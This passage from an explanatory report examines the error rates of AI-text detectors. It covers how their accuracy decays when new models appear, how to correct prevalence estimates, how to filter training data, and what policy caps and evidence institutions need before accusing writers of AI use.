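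At the 3.8% detection rate for Muse-Glimmer, however, it would find only 4% of them. The calculation also assumes errors are independent, so it understates the risk to a person whose style the detector regularly mistakes for a model's. A site should therefore look for other signs of automation, such as many accounts posting at the same times, before closing an account.

### Estimating how much text is machine-written

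Prevalence estimates accuse nobody, and researchers can correct them for known errors. Let q be the share of a collection that the detector flags, p the true share of machine text, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Then

q = pd + (1 − p)f, so p = (q − f) / (d − f)

In the example of 10,000 submissions, the up-to-date detector flags 10.8%, and the formula gives the true share of 10%. After the new model arrives, the detector flags 3.56%. A researcher who still assumes 99% detection would estimate that models wrote 2.6% of the submissions, and would mistake the detector's decay for a fall in AI use. Using the correct detection rate of 26.6% restores the estimate to 10%.

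A detector's miss rate is often unknown. The study of admissions essays could measure false positives on older essays but not misses, because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI. For misses, it relied on earlier tests, which found few on fully machine-written text. Those tests don't show how often the detector misses text from models released afterwards.

Estimates also depend on what the detector counts as machine text. In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, Richard She ran Pangram on full papers from 13 journals. It found almost no machine text in papers from 2021 to 2024, but at least one machine-written passage in 12.4% of papers from 2025. Yet Nakajima and Mizuno cite an estimate, based on unusual changes in vocabulary, that models were used in at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. Lightly edited text that Pangram classifies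 as human could explain much of the difference. Estimates like these are useful for following a trend if the detector's errors stay stable or the researcher measures them again each year.

### Filtering training data

A company collecting human text to train a model can usually tolerate losing some of it by mistake. In the example, the combined screen would discard 1,071 human texts, or 11.9%, but leave only 14 machine texts among the 7,943 it kept. It is therefore a good filter, even though it is the worst screen for accusing people. The detector that misses the new model would leave 734 machine texts, 7.6% of what it keeps.

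The main danger is that false flags concentrate on certain kinds of writing. A filter that often flags bilingual web pages, for example, would remove many of them from the training data. The company can check this by comparing how much it discards from each language and genre.

### Policy caps

Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions decide how many false accusations they can accept before choosing a detector. Chicago Booth's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* explains that an institution sets a policy cap, such as flagging at most 0.5% of human texts, and adjusts each detector's threshold to meet it. The institution can then compare how much machine text each detector still catches. A later version by Jabarian and Imas also allows a cap on missed machine text, which would suit a company filtering training data.

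A cap on the false positive rate makes the choice explicit, but 0.5% is loose for accusations. It permits 45 false flags among 9,000 human submissions. A journal that wants to average no more than one false flag among that many needs a rate of about one in 9,000. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take a test on about 27,000 human texts with no false flags.

The cap also has to apply to current writing of the kind the institution receives. Because the cap doesn't limit how much machine text the detector misses, the institution should set a minimum detection rate for each widely used model, and treat unflagged texts as unchecked whenever the detector falls below that rate.

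### Conditions that follow from decay

An accuracy claim should name the detector version, the generators in the test, and the kind and dates of the human text. An editor can't tell from "99% accurate" alone whether the detector was trained or tested on text from the model that authors adopted last month. Epoch AI recorded the exact versions it used because detector makers can update their products without notice.

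Such claims should also expire. Nakajima and Mizuno call benchmark accuracy provisional, and their results for Pangram 3.3.2 lost much of their practical value within weeks, when the company withdrew that version. An institution could let a claim lapse when the detector changes or a new model comes into wide use, then retest the detector on text from both older and newer models.

Institutions should keep the text, the score and the detector version behind each decision. If later testing shows that a version wrongly flagged some kind of writing, they can reopen the affected cases.

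Before imposing a penalty, an institution needs evidence that doesn't come from a detector, such as drafts, invented references or a conversation in which the author explains the argument. A second detector adds less evidence than it seems to, because different tools can react to the same writing habits. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, long words and academic vocabulary were associated with higher scores from both Pangram and GPTZero. Honest writers sometimes have no drafts, so the accused person should be able to offer other evidence and appeal to someone who hasn't already ruled on the score.
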